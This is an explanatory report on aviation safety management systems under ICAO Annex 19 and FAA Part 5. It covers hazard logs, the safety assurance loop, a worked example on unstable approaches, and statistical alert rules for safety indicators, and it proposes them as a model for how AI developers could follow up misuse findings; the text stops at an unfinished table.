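# The safety assurance loop in aviation safety management systems as a model for AI developers

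## What is an aviation safety management system?

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. Airlines, aircraft makers, airports and air traffic services have them because governments require it. The same kind of arrangements could address a problem faced by companies that offer AI models to the public. Suppose a developer discovers that people are using its model to write ransomware, although its risk assessment rated that as unlikely because the model was supposed to refuse. Staff close the accounts, and in a busy company the response can easily stop there. The company also needs to make sure that the people responsible for the risk assessment hear about the discovery and correct the assessment if it was wrong, and that somebody strengthens the safeguard and later checks whether the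 stronger one works.

Aviation is an obvious place to look for a model because its regulators legally require companies to follow up on the safety problems they find. In the United States, the federal rule, published in eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, applies when an airline finds an ineffective safeguard or a new hazard while assessing its own performance. The airline must then put the problem through its formal process for managing risk. Aviation has had such rules for more than a decade and in many countries, so there is a record of how they work and how they fail. Airlines' low accident rate is another reason to look at aviation, though flying had been getting safer for decades before anyone required a safety management system.

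### ICAO and the force of its standards

The international rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO publishes its technical rules as numbered annexes to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. Annex 19, on safety management, is meant to help states manage aviation safety risks together with the companies they oversee, according to ICAO's *Safety Management*.

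An annex contains Standards, which use the word "shall", and Recommended Practices, which use "should". States undertake to conform to Standards because they recognise that applying them uniformly is necessary for the safety or regularity of international flights. They undertake only to try to follow Recommended Practices. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the package sent to governments with the latest changes, describes Standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a state except where the state has notified ICAO of a difference between the Standard and its own rules or practice. Article 38 of the Convention makes that notification compulsory. An amendment takes effect unless a majority of states disapprove, and ICAO counts a government that does not reply as not disapproving.

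An ICAO Standard applies to an airline once the airline's government puts it into national law, because ICAO does not regulate airlines itself. ICAO gives governments a list of tasks for doing this. Governments identify the rule-making procedure they need, draft and adopt the regulations, file any differences from the Standard, train their inspectors and write guidance and checklists for them. They also require each service provider, which is Annex 19's term for an organisation that must have an SMS, to update its system. Besides passing regulations, a state needs staff, facilities and effective enforcement to comply.

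It is hard to tell from the notifications how many states get that far. A state can report that its rule is stricter than the Standard, different in character, or less protective or missing altogether, but ICAO's governing bodies have complained repeatedly that states do not keep these reports timely and current. Audits, which ICAO has used since 1999 to check how states oversee safety, are a second source of evidence. According to ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, the audits include new questions about SMS from 1 August 2026.

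### Hazard, risk and control

An airport with a pond beside its runway illustrates the difference between a hazard and a safety risk. Gulls gather on the pond and fly across the path of departing aircraft. The gulls are the hazard, which in Annex 19 means a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an incident or accident. One possible consequence is that a gull goes into an engine at take-off. The safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of such consequences. Because it is an estimate, it can be wrong. If the airport expected one bird strike a year and pilots report three in a month, it has to revise its assessment of the risk, even if nothing about the pond has changed.

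A risk control is a measure that removes a hazard or reduces the probability or severity of its consequences. The airport could drain the pond, or it could send out a patrol to scare the birds before each departure. Annex 19 uses the term without defining it, while the US rule briefly defines it in much the same way. The US definition of a hazard also adds the word "foreseeably", so the condition or object must be one that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident. The international wording is not final. Belshaw (2026), in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, written for the international federation of air traffic controllers, mentions that a working group of ICAO's expert panel is assigned to draft a new definition of safety risk.

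The airport keeps all this in a hazard log, the record of identified hazards with their assessed risks, controls, owners and review dates. The entry for the gulls would give the estimated risk, the patrol as the control, the manager responsible for it and the date of the next review. Annex 19 requires "SMS operational records" without using the term "hazard log", and lets the organisation decide whether to keep them as separate documents or as part of others. Outside aviation, a hazard log is usually called a risk register.

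### The four components and twelve elements

Appendix 2 of Annex 19 sets out what an SMS must contain. ICAO presents the list as a minimum.

| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety policy, objectives and resources | Management commitment; safety accountability and responsibilities; appointment of key safety personnel; coordination of emergency response planning; SMS documentation |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; safety risk assessment and mitigation |
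| Safety assurance | Safety performance measurement and monitoring; the management of change; continual improvement of the SMS |
| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication |

The policy elements mostly set out who is accountable for what. Each organisation identifies an accountable executive, a single named person who is accountable for the SMS and signs the safety policy. The executive can delegate tasks to other managers, but not the accountability. Under the US rule (eCFR), this person must also control the money and staff that the operations need, so a safety officer without a budget would not qualify. The organisation must specify which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable. It also appoints a safety manager to implement and maintain the system, who may have other duties as long as they create no conflict of interest. The policy must also state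 when disciplinary action would not apply, which matters to anyone thinking of reporting a mistake.

Safety risk management is the process of analysing a system, identifying hazards, assessing their risk and designing controls. At the airport, this means noticing the pond, estimating the risk the gulls pose to departing aircraft and deciding on a patrol. Annex 19 requires organisations to look for hazards both reactively, from things that have already gone wrong, and proactively. Amendment 2 makes explicit that the search must cover an organisation's interfaces with others, such as the airport's dealings with the airlines that use it.

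Safety assurance begins once the patrol is running. It checks whether controls work in service and whether new hazards have appeared. The organisation must be able to measure its safety performance, track progress towards its own objectives and validate that its risk controls are effective. Checking compliance is not enough to show that a control is effective. An auditor may find that the patrol went out every morning as the procedure requires, while bird strikes keep rising because the gulls have grown used to it. An assessment can also go out of date because the operation changes, which the management of change covers. An airport that moves its first departures to dawn, when the birds are feeding, has to identify how the new timetable affects the risk. Under continual improvement, the organisation examines the SMS itself in the same way. Assurance also sends ineffective controls and new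 hazards back to risk management, completing the cycle this report calls the assurance loop.

Safety promotion may include posters in the crew room, but it also requires the organisation to explain why it has taken particular safety actions and introduced or changed procedures, so that the people who work with a control know what it is for.

Appendix 2 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which assessment method to use or how soon a finding must lead to a change. It requires processes but leaves much of their quality to the organisation, to guidance and to the national authority that must accept the SMS. Two airlines could therefore satisfy the framework's twelve elements with systems of very different quality.

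### Who must have one

Annex 19 requires states to impose an SMS on airlines and helicopter operators that fly internationally for commercial purposes, and on the approved maintenance organisations that serve them. States must also impose one on companies that design or manufacture aircraft, engines or propellers, on air traffic services, on certified aerodromes, and on approved training organisations that are exposed to flight risks when they teach. Amendment 2 added certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and those operators' maintenance organisations. For private operators that fly large or turbojet aeroplanes internationally, the state that registers the aircraft must set separate criteria. The requirement still excludes ground handling companies, which load baggage and service aircraft on the ground, but ICAO now recommends that states consider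 whether to extend it to further sectors and mentions ground handling as a candidate.

The American list leaves out maintenance organisations and flight schools, though Annex 19 includes many of them. The list is in Part 5, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued in January 2015 and widened in April 2024. The text in eCFR now covers airlines, commuter and charter operators, certain operators of sightseeing flights, aircraft makers that hold the approvals for both a design and its production, and companies that license a design to another manufacturer.

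The deadlines differ too. Airlines that already had an SMS the FAA accepted had until 28 May 2025 to bring it into line with the revised rule. Existing commuter, charter and sightseeing operators have until 28 May 2027 to put an SMS into operation and declare that they comply. Existing aircraft makers had to submit an implementation plan by 28 November 2024 and must have the SMS in operation by 28 May 2027. A company that applies for production approval later has 36 months from the date it submits its plan. As of December 2026, the American rule therefore does not yet require established aircraft makers to have a complete SMS in operation, although airlines have been under Part 5 for years. A business with a single pilot who does all the work is exempt from several provisions, including the confidential reporting system for employees.

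### From the first edition to Amendment 2

Before Annex 19, ICAO's provisions on safety management were spread across its annexes on personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes. Two conferences in Montréal, in 2006 and 2010, recommended a separate annex on the subject. ICAO's Council adopted the first edition on 25 February 2013, and it became applicable that November. That edition mostly consolidated existing provisions. In March 2016 the Council adopted Amendment 1, which made substantive changes, such as extending the annex to makers of engines and propellers and turning guidance on protecting safety information into Standards and Recommended Practices. The resulting second edition became applicable on 7 November 2019.

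Amendment 2 followed on 23 June 2025 and became applicable on 26 November 2026. ICAO's *Products and Services Catalogue* (2025) lists a third edition of Annex 19, dated November 2025, which presumably includes it. The amendment covers more organisations and calls for every service provider to describe its system and its connections to other organisations. It also gives states more to do in analysing and sharing safety data, and it replaces the "acceptable level of safety performance" that each state had to establish with requirements on indicators and targets. The central duty of assurance has hardly changed, since the old text already required organisations to validate the effectiveness of their risk controls.

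These changes take years to make and adopt. ICAO's technical commission first reviewed the proposals in February 2023, nearly four years before they became applicable, and 83 states had sent comments by the final review. ICAO expects service providers to need one to two years for most of the SMS changes and two to five for the reordered provisions on measuring safety performance, so the date a Standard becomes applicable is a poor guide to when practice changes. Belshaw puts the final review of Amendment 3 in early 2029.

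The guidance has lagged behind the rules. States and companies rely on ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859) to learn how to meet Annex 19, and ICAO had planned a fifth edition for the end of 2025. According to Belshaw, publication slipped to the first half of 2026, with the aim of releasing it before the November date. The May supplement to ICAO's *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026) does not list the fifth edition, and neither do the June and August supplements. In July, ICAO's website of practical examples still followed the 2018 fourth edition. Organisations preparing for Amendment 2 did have one new manual, ICAO's *Safety Intelligence Manual* (Doc 10159), which takes over and expands the older manual's material on collecting and analysing safety data.

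At an AI developer, a misuse finding is evidence from a deployed AI system that someone used or tried to use it to cause harm, such as a series of conversations in which a customer builds ransomware. The developer's equivalent of the hazard log is its risk register, which may be one document or several risk assessments.

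## How does a report lead back to a risk control?

The assurance section of Annex 19's Appendix 2, as ICAO amended it in 2025, requires an organisation to validate its risk controls but only implies that a failed control leads back to a new risk assessment. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, in its fourth edition of 2018, partly fills this gap by explaining that an organisation "may" take the deviations it finds back through risk management, and that checking a control may lead it to choose a different one. However, the manual is guidance, and the word "may" imposes no obligation.

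US law requires this step in two sections of Part 5, as published by eCFR. Section 5.73(b) applies when a company assesses its own safety performance. Section 5.51(d) lists ineffective controls and new hazards among the occasions for risk management, along with new systems, revised systems and new operating procedures. An airline therefore has to put a failed control through the same risk management process as a new fleet of aircraft.

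### From data to an assessment

Section 5.71(a) requires a company to have eight sources of data. It must monitor its operational processes and watch for changes in its operating environment. It must audit its processes and systems, and evaluate them along with the SMS. It must investigate incidents and accidents, reports that someone may have broken a regulation or ignored a risk control, and hazard warnings from outside the company. The eighth source is a confidential system through which employees can report hazards and propose solutions without fear of reprisal. Companies that both design and produce an aircraft must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' reports every six months.

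Audits and evaluations have different purposes. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), the guidance for airlines and smaller operators, says an audit checks whether people in a department follow the practices they should, while an evaluation is typically an independent review that gives the accountable executive an overall picture. The FAA lets auditors examine colleagues in their own department as long as they do not audit their own work. ICAO's manual is slightly stricter and says internal audits work best when the auditors are independent of the function they examine.

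Section 5.71(b) then requires the company to analyse the data it has collected. The FAA warns in its guidance that companies commonly treat each employee report or audit finding in isolation, and so miss problems that show up only across many of them. The voluntary programmes the FAA encourages do not solve this problem by themselves. One of them, flight operations quality assurance, has airlines collect and analyse data from aircraft recorders but does not oblige them to correct anything. Another, the Aviation Safety Action Program, requires corrective action on employees' reports but no search for patterns across them. ICAO requires operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms to include flight data analysis in their SMS, whereas Part 5 leaves it optional.

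Under section 5.73(a), the company uses the analysis to assess its safety performance against its objectives. In this assessment, it must ensure that people comply with the risk controls, evaluate how well the SMS performs, and identify any controls that do not work. It must also identify new hazards and changes in the operating environment that could introduce them.

Part 5 does not set an interval for these assessments, but the FAA expects each company to set one in its own procedures, short enough to allow timely changes. The interval matters because the duty in section 5.73(b) arises "upon completion of the assessment", so a report does not trigger that duty until someone has assessed it.

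### Four outcomes of an assessment

The FAA's *Safety Management Oversight of Design and Production Approval Holders* (2025) is an order to the inspectors who oversee aircraft makers. An appendix lists four general outcomes, and the guidance for airlines has almost the same list.

| What the assessment finds | What the company does next | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is acceptable and the company is meeting its objectives | Continues to monitor | § 5.71 |
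| People are not following a control or a rule, or lack the resources to do so | Takes corrective action | § 5.75 |
| People follow the control, but it does not produce the result | Reassesses the risk | §§ 5.73(b), 5.51(d) |
| A hazard is new or uncontrolled | Reassesses the risk | §§ 5.73(b), 5.51(d) |

When people ignore a control, the finding should lead only to correction, because the bad result is weak evidence about the control's design and a company that redesigned it might discard something that works. Sometimes the company also has no choice. The FAA gives the example of an airline that has missed an airworthiness directive, a compulsory repair or inspection, on one aircraft. The airline must carry it out, whatever a new risk assessment might conclude. If the cause was a clerk who entered the record wrongly, more training for the clerk may be enough. Section 5.73(b) fits this reasoning,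 because it covers findings about the SMS, ineffective controls, changes and new hazards but omits findings about compliance.

If people follow a procedure fully and the problem continues, the original risk assessment is wrong, because it counted on a reduction in risk that the control does not deliver. An AI model's safeguards could fail in the same way, running exactly as designed while a ransomware request gets through. A new hazard also needs risk management, because nobody has assessed it before.

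The weak point in the scheme is that people often ignore a control because the control itself is flawed. If pilots keep skipping a checklist item that comes at the busiest moment of the flight, retraining them will not help much. The FAA partly accepts this. It tells companies to find out why an employee did not follow a procedure, and whether the problem lies with the employee or the system. ICAO goes further, recommending in its manual that the causes of any non-compliance feed into risk management. That will produce more reassessments, some unnecessary, but it looks like the better practice when several people have independently broken the same procedure.

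An FAA example shows how a report that looks like a simple breach can reveal a new hazard. An employee at a fictional operator called Flyslow Aviation reports that the tool room has issued an uncalibrated tool to a technician. Regulations require calibrated tools, so Flyslow could have just corrected the breach. But after an investigation finds that the tool room has switched from manual to computer tracking since the last audit, Flyslow treats uncalibrated tools as a new hazard and opens a risk assessment. It audits the tracking software, has staff check expiry dates at the start of each shift and puts up signs reminding technicians to check them too. It then monitors the tool room for a set period, finds no further cases and ends the special monitoring. If the manager had only spoken to the person who handed out the tool, any errors in the software would have remained.

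### A worked example: unstable approaches at one airport

In an invented example, an airline flies to a coastal airport where the runway ends at the sea. The airline's hazard log includes unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is close to the ground but still too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing. Crews must slow to 180 knots by the time they are ten miles from the runway. If the approach is still unstable at 1,000 feet, they must go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

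In April a first officer files a confidential report. Controllers had kept the aircraft at 4,000 feet until it was nine miles out, and the crew went around because they could not descend and slow down at the same time. By itself, the report seems to describe an isolated event that the crew handled correctly. The airline's safety analyst pulls the flight data for January to March and finds 12 unstable approaches in 400 landings at this airport, or 30 per 1,000, up from 5 per 1,000 in the same months of the previous year. The new rate is well above the alert level that the airline set in advance as a reason to investigate.

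The chief pilot, who is responsible for the procedure, assesses the 12 cases. In one, the crew passed the ten-mile point at 210 knots. The airline finds out why and gives the two pilots a simulator session, which is corrective action under section 5.75. In the other 11, the crews followed the procedure and slowed down, but their approaches were still unstable. The control has failed, so the airline has to go back to risk management.

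**Analysing the system.** Section 5.53 requires the airline to consider the system's purpose, operating environment, procedures, people, equipment and interfaces with others. The FAA added interfaces to the list in 2024. In this case, the interface with air traffic control matters most. In January the controllers introduced a departure route that passes beneath the arriving aircraft. They used to let arrivals descend from 4,000 feet about 13 miles from the runway, but now they wait until nine miles. From 13 miles an aircraft has to lose about 300 feet per mile, which is normal. From nine miles it has to lose almost 450, and a jet descending that steeply hardly slows down. The late descent is a hazard that was not in the log.

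**Assessing the risk.** Under section 5.55, the airline analyses the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. Because the risk concerns the possible accident and not the hazard, the airline has to estimate how likely an aircraft is to run off the end of the runway, which is much rarer than an unstable approach. It rates an overrun as catastrophic because of the sea, and raises its likelihood from "improbable" to "remote". In the FAA's sample risk matrix for airlines, this moves the risk from medium to high. The airline's policy does not allow it to accept this high risk without new controls.

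**Designing a control and evaluating it before use.** The chief pilot's first idea is to have crews slow to landing speed 15 miles out. Section 5.55(d) requires the airline to evaluate whether the risk will be acceptable with a proposed control before using the control. The FAA advises looking at this stage for "substitute risk", meaning new hazards that the control creates. The controllers point out that faster traffic would catch up with an aircraft flying so slowly that far out. In the revised version, crews begin to slow at 12 miles and have the landing gear and flaps down before they leave 4,000 feet. If they still have no permission to descend at nine miles, they ask for a longer route. The airline tries this in a simulator and finds that crews can fly it stably.

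**Notifying others.** The best solution would be an earlier descent, which only air traffic control can provide. Section 5.57, also added in 2024, requires the airline to notify any organisation that contributes to the safety of its services and that, as far as the airline knows, could address the hazard. The airline therefore writes to the air traffic service and describes the late descents.

The hazard log now contains the following entries.

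| | November, before the report | June, after reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft arrive fast at a runway that ends at the sea | Controllers delay descent until nine miles out, which leaves aircraft high and fast |
| Possible consequence | Overrun into the sea | Overrun into the sea |
| Evidence | 5 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings | 30 per 1,000; crews followed the speed control in 11 of 12 cases |
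| Risk with the old controls | Catastrophic, improbable: medium | Catastrophic, remote: high |
| Controls | 180 knots by ten miles; go around if unstable at 1,000 feet | Start slowing at 12 miles; gear and flaps down before leaving 4,000 feet; longer route if no descent by nine miles; go around if unstable at 1,000 feet |
| Risk with the new controls | Not applicable | Catastrophic, improbable: medium, to be confirmed in service |
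| Owner | Chief pilot | Chief pilot |
| Risk accepted by | Director of operations | Director of operations |
| Notified | Nobody | Air traffic service |
| Next review | Following November | End of September |

The accepted risk is "medium" in both columns, so a summary chart would show no change. But the November rating was based on a descent that controllers stopped giving in January, and the June rating is based on a simulator trial, so the airline still needs evidence from ordinary flights. From July to September it records three unstable approaches in 420 landings, about 7 per 1,000, and ends the special monitoring while keeping the indicator. Three events are too few to tell whether 7 is really worse than the old rate of 5. If the rate had stayed near 30, the new control would have been ineffective too, and the airline would have had to start again.

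### What the law leaves to the company

Part 5 would have allowed this airline to do much less. Section 5.55(b) lets each company define its own process for deciding which risks are acceptable. If the chief pilot had judged the higher risk acceptable under that process, risk management would have ended without a new control. The sections on the loop also do not set a deadline for the reassessment or require the airline to stop flying to the airport in the meantime. They require the company to make a new decision about the risk, and the quality of that decision depends on the people who make it.

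The notification duty is also limited. The FAA explains that a company does not typically have to notify competitors, because they do not contribute to the safety of its services. This airline need not tell other airlines that fly into the same airport, even though they may have the same problem.

A warning can also pass from company to company without anyone having to report back. In another of the FAA's fictional cases, a pilot notices that the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, has made a wrong turn near high ground. The airline notifies the aircraft maker, which investigates and notifies the supplier of the navigation database. The airline and the aircraft maker have then met the notification requirement, although neither knows yet whether the supplier will correct the database. A company under Part 5 must investigate a warning it receives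 from outside, but Part 5 does not cover air traffic control or some suppliers.

### Managing change

The route change in the example came from outside the airline, and the airline noticed it three months late. Annex 19 expects organisations to identify changes that may affect risk, and ICAO's manual describes how they can do so. The organisation defines the change and the reason for it, and works out which people, equipment and other organisations it will affect. It identifies the hazards, including any effect on existing controls for other risks, and assesses them through its ordinary risk management process. It then draws up a plan that gives each task a date and a person responsible. The person with overall authority for the change signs to confirm that it is safe to go ahead. Finally, the organisation decides what to check during and after the change to test the assumptions behind it.

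The airline could have used these steps in January if the air traffic service had told it about the new route. The airline would have asked which of its controls depended on the old descent, and the speed rule would have been an obvious candidate.

Each organisation has to decide which changes call for this formal process. ICAO's suggestions include new technology, restructuring, a change in key personnel and a significant change in staffing. Small changes often go unnoticed individually, but their combined effect can be considerable. To catch them, ICAO suggests that the organisation review its system description regularly, because most aviation organisations change all the time.

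Part 5 has no separate element called management of change. It covers the same work through the duty to apply risk management to new and revised systems and the duty to monitor the operating environment. The FAA reads the first duty broadly. Under its guidance to airlines, even a manual update starts the risk management process, although the process can be very short. If an airline only changes names on its organisational chart, a manager checks for new hazards, finds none and ticks a box. This is stricter than letting the airline decide which changes should start the process, but it risks teaching managers to tick the box without checking for hazards.

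### What the accountable executive reviews

The assessments under section 5.73 must include reviews by the accountable executive. Section 5.25 also requires the executive to review safety performance regularly and to direct the actions needed to address substandard performance. In the example, the executive would want to see the rise in unstable approaches, the reassessed risk, the new control and, in September, the evidence that it works. The FAA does not define "regularly", but it expects reviews to be frequent enough for the company to correct problems in good time, and to be documented.

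The FAA wants the "process owner", the manager responsible for a particular operation, to identify its hazards, design its controls and accept its risks, as long as the company has given that manager the authority. The executive does not normally decide on each risk, and safety staff help with the analysis but are not expected to accept risk on a manager's behalf. This arrangement leaves the decision to someone who understands the operation and can change it. It also means that the person who decides whether a control has failed often designed it and may have to find the money for a better one.

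Part 5 limits this conflict in two ways. Managers designated by the executive must monitor the controls and report regularly to the executive, and the FAA recommends that they have enough direct access and independence to do so. The executive also has authority over money and staff. This matters most when people are not following a control because they lack the resources, since retraining does not fix a shortage of mechanics. In a very small company, the executive may also be the process owner, which removes most of this protection.

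### What each step leaves on record

Section 5.97 requires a company to keep the outputs of risk management for as long as the control remains relevant to the operation, and the outputs of safety assurance for at least five years. The company must also keep hazard notifications and its safety messages to employees for at least 24 months. The airline in the example would keep the analysis of its 12 unstable approaches for at least five years, its letter to the air traffic service for at least two years, and the risk assessment behind the new procedure for as long as crews use that procedure.

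The FAA provides sample worksheets that a company can turn into a hazard log, though no section of Part 5 requires a document by that name. The worksheets have columns for the hazard, its potential consequences, the severity and likelihood before and after control, any substitute risk, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The FAA asks small operators whether they have a hazard log and, "more importantly," whether they use it.

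According to the FAA, a company does not have to keep its risk management documents if it found the risk acceptable or introduced no control. The agency recommends keeping them anyway, so that later teams can see what earlier ones considered. A company that keeps only the required records will have a full file on every control it introduced, but if it reviewed a warning and decided to do nothing, it may have only the assurance record, which it can discard after five years.

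## When does an indicator call for action?

The airline in the worked example investigated its unstable approaches after the rate reached 30 per 1,000 landings, far above its alert level. Most changes are smaller. If the rate had risen from 5 to 8, nobody could have told at a glance whether a control was failing or the rise was due to chance. An airline that investigates every small rise will waste much of its effort on chance variation, but if it waits until it is certain a control is failing, an accident may happen first.

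### Objectives, indicators and targets

In Amendment 2, ICAO defines a safety objective as "a statement of a desired safety outcome". A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric for measuring and monitoring safety performance, including progress towards an objective. A target is the value the organisation intends an indicator to reach over a given period.

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* gives the example of an organisation that recorded 100 runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) per million movements in 2018 and aims to halve that rate by 2022. The indicator is the yearly rate, and the targets are fewer than 78 excursions per million movements in 2019, 64 in 2020 and 55 in 2021. The organisation meets the first target but misses the second. By then the rate has also passed its alert level, which ICAO now calls a "trigger", in two consecutive periods. The missed target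 means that improvement is slower than planned, while the alert means that the rate is higher than expected from its past behaviour and starts the kind of assessment that the airline made of its unstable approaches.

Most indicators need to be rates, because counts rise and fall with traffic. In an example from ICAO's manual, controllers record three aircraft straying from their assigned altitude in July and six in August. If August had twice as many flights, the rate is unchanged, although ICAO wrongly concludes that it has fallen.

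### Outcomes, precursors and controls

An organisation can measure the harm it wants to prevent, the lesser events that tend to come before it, or the controls meant to stop it. These examples come from ICAO's manual and from SM ICG's *Measuring Safety Performance* (2013), a guide by a group of national aviation regulators.

| Danger | Outcome | Precursor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the runway | Runway excursions per 1,000 landings | Unstable approaches per 1,000 landings | Percentage of pilots trained in stabilised approaches |
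| Birds | Bird strikes | Bird sightings near aircraft; radar detections of birds | Frequency of bird scaring |
| Faulty manufacture | Accidents and incidents due to manufacturing | Safety reports due to manufacturing errors | Percentage of duplicate inspections that find an error |

Both organisations call outcome and precursor indicators "lagging", because they count events that have already happened, and call measures of safety activities "leading".

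Precursors happen more often than accidents, so they can give an earlier warning, but only if they share causes with the accident. SM ICG advises companies to show a correlation before they call one event a precursor of another. Without that evidence, an airline could spend years making a minor event less frequent when it has little to do with accidents.

Many of the published control indicators measure only activity. The airport in the first section could report a perfect score for the frequency of bird scaring while the gulls got used to the patrol. The share of flocks that leave when the patrol arrives would be a better measure of whether the patrol works. Duplicate inspections, in which a second inspector checks work that has already passed, come closer to measuring effectiveness, because each error they find is one the first check missed. The company also knows how many it made, so it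 can calculate a failure rate.

### The alert rule

The third edition of the manual, which ICAO published in 2013, offers a statistical way to set alert levels. The organisation takes an indicator's values for the preceding year and calculates their mean, μ, and their standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely they scatter around the mean:

SD = √(Σ(X − μ)² / N)

Here X is each value and N is the number of values. The organisation then draws three lines for the new year, at one, two and three SDs above the mean. An alert occurs if one point lies above the highest line, two in a row lie above the middle line, or three in a row lie above the lowest.

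Suppose an airline's monthly rate of some event last year had a mean of 2.0 per 1,000 flights and an SD of 0.5. This year's lines are then at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5.

| Rates in three successive months | Alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.8, 3.6 | Yes | One month above 3.5 |
| 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 | Yes | Two in a row above 3.0 |
| 2.6, 2.8, 2.7 | Yes | Three in a row above 2.5 |
| 2.9, 2.4, 3.3 | No | None above 3.5, and the high months are not consecutive |

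No month in the series 2.6, 2.8, 2.7 looks alarming on its own, but three in a row above the lowest line are unlikely to occur by chance. If the rates vary at random in a normal distribution, a month is above that line about 16% of the time, and three consecutive months are above it only 0.4% of the time. The whole rule produces a false alert in fewer than one month in 170. An airline that watches 20 unrelated indicators should still expect about one false alert a year.

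This rule is no longer ICAO's current guidance. *ICAO Safety Management Manual Doc 9859*, an online summary, states that the fourth edition of 2018 supersedes the third "in its entirety", and ICAO presents the fourth edition on its website. The fourth edition still adds SDs to the mean, but its chapter on safety performance has no rule about two or three points in a row. Its example suggests that action may be needed once the trend passes one or two SDs. ICAO also notes that Annex 19 does not require a trigger for each indicator.

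A company can still use the 2013 rule as a convention. The rule has several weaknesses, but it is probably better than acting on every month above the lowest line, which would cause about two false alarms a year for each indicator.

The lines depend on how much data the company has. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, a worked example, uses four yearly rates: 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their mean is 3 and their SD is 0.5, which puts the highest line at 4.5. Statisticians usually divide by N − 1 instead of N when they estimate an SD from a small sample, which would raise the line to 4.7.

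The rule can also fail to detect a slow deterioration. If the airline's rate settled at 2.3, it could stay there indefinitely without an alert. Hospitals use similar charts, and *Guide to intepreting SPC charts* (2025), from ELFT, a National Health Service trust in London, has a rule that would detect this shift by treating eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the mean as a signal. The rule applies both above and below the mean, which is useful because a sudden fall in reported events may mean that people have stopped reporting them.

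The yearly reset makes drift harder to see. If this year's mean rises to 2.4 and the SD stays at 0.5, next year's highest line will be at 3.9, and a month at 3.6 will no longer cause an alert by itself. A more erratic year also raises the lines, as ICAO acknowledges. A company can avoid this by keeping the old lines until it has a good reason to change them.

Finally, chance variation in the rate depends on traffic. An airline with 8,000 flights a month and a rate of 2.0 events per 1,000 flights expects 16 events. If events occur independently, the SD of the count is the square root of 16, or 4 events, which is 0.5 per 1,000 flights. In a quiet month with 2,000 flights, the airline expects 4 events with an SD of 2, which is 1.0 per 1,000. Alert lines set for 8,000 flights would then give far too many false alarms.

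ICAO describes a trigger as a sign that an activity has moved beyond a preset limit, which does not necessarily mean that something has failed. It cautions that triggers suit purely technical systems, such as engines that produce large amounts of data, better than systems in which people interact with procedures and technology.

### Rare events

The alert rule isn't useful for rare events. Suppose an airline had one serious incident last year. The monthly mean is 0.08 and the SD is 0.28, so the highest line is at about 0.9 incidents, and the next incident will trigger an alert whenever it happens. But the airline should investigate a serious incident with or without an alert.

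A year without incidents proves little about whether an airline's safety has changed. If an airline averages one incident a year and incidents occur independently, the probability of a year with none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the rate has doubled to two a year, that probability is still about 14%. Two incidents in a year don't show that the rate has risen either, because an airline that still averages one a year has about a 26% chance of two or more.

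A run of flights without an event puts only an upper limit on the event rate. If each flight has the same probability p of an event, the probability of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of the rate at 95% confidence. After 3,000 flights without an event, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000. An airline that flies 100,000 times a year would need 30 years without an accident to show that its accident rate is below one per million flights, and by then its aircraft, crews and procedures would have changed.

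ICAO warns that relying on accident figures can create false confidence in a system that is "perilously close to an accident". SM ICG adds that these figures come too late to act on, and that a chance accident can draw resources towards a problem that does not predict the next accident. One remedy is to combine figures from many companies. Another is to rely on precursors and controls, which give a single company enough events or tests to analyse.

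### From an acceptable level to several kinds of evidence

Governments faced the same difficulty with whole national aviation systems when they had to set the "acceptable level of safety performance" that Amendment 2 removed. SM ICG's *Guidance for Comprehensive Safety Performance Management in a State Safety Programme* (2019) describes this as the level a state is willing to accept. To establish it, a state identified its most significant risks, set objectives, indicators and targets, and periodically judged whether the results were good enough. The judgment also covered how well the state had implemented ICAO's standards and its own safety programme.

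States found this hard, and ICAO gives their difficulties as the reason for dropping the concept. It refers to problems in establishing meaningful indicators with the available data. The rarity of accidents must have contributed. A small state with 50,000 departures and no accidents in a year can say with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below 60 per million departures.

Under the new Standard, states establish indicators, "supported by qualitative means as needed", and set targets "where appropriate". A note to the requirements for service providers likewise refers them to guidance on indicators, qualitative means and the appropriate use of targets.

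Qualitative evidence could include an assessment of a company's safety culture or of how well its SMS works. Such evidence is easier to distort than a number, and SM ICG suggests reducing subjectivity by having staff who did not define the indicator evaluate it. But a careful study of one near-collision can reveal more about a control than an indicator staying at zero for five years, so allowing qualitative evidence looks like an improvement.

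### How targets can distort the figures

An organization can meet a small improvement target by chance. The 2013 manual gives a 5% improvement on the previous year's mean as a sample target. For the airline with a mean of 2.0 and a monthly SD of 0.5, the target would be 1.9. If its true rate stays at exactly 2.0, the airline still has about a one in four chance of meeting the target through random variation.

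A target is riskier when people can meet it by changing what they report. ICAO warns that a maximum number of safety reports could discourage staff from reporting, while a minimum could lead them to report trivial matters. The risk is greater if managers' pay depends on the result. Yet ICAO's examples of safety objectives include "increase safety reporting levels", which would be risky as a numerical target. ICAO recommends watching the trend in reports instead.

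A company can set safer targets for how it responds to reports. SM ICG's examples include the percentage of reports whose reporter received feedback within ten working days. Managers can improve that figure without discouraging anyone from reporting, although they could still send worthless replies. Flight recorders also help, because they record an unstable approach whether or not the crew reports it.

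### Indicators of misuse

An AI developer could use all three kinds of indicator. For ransomware, the candidates might include the following.

| Kind | Candidate indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
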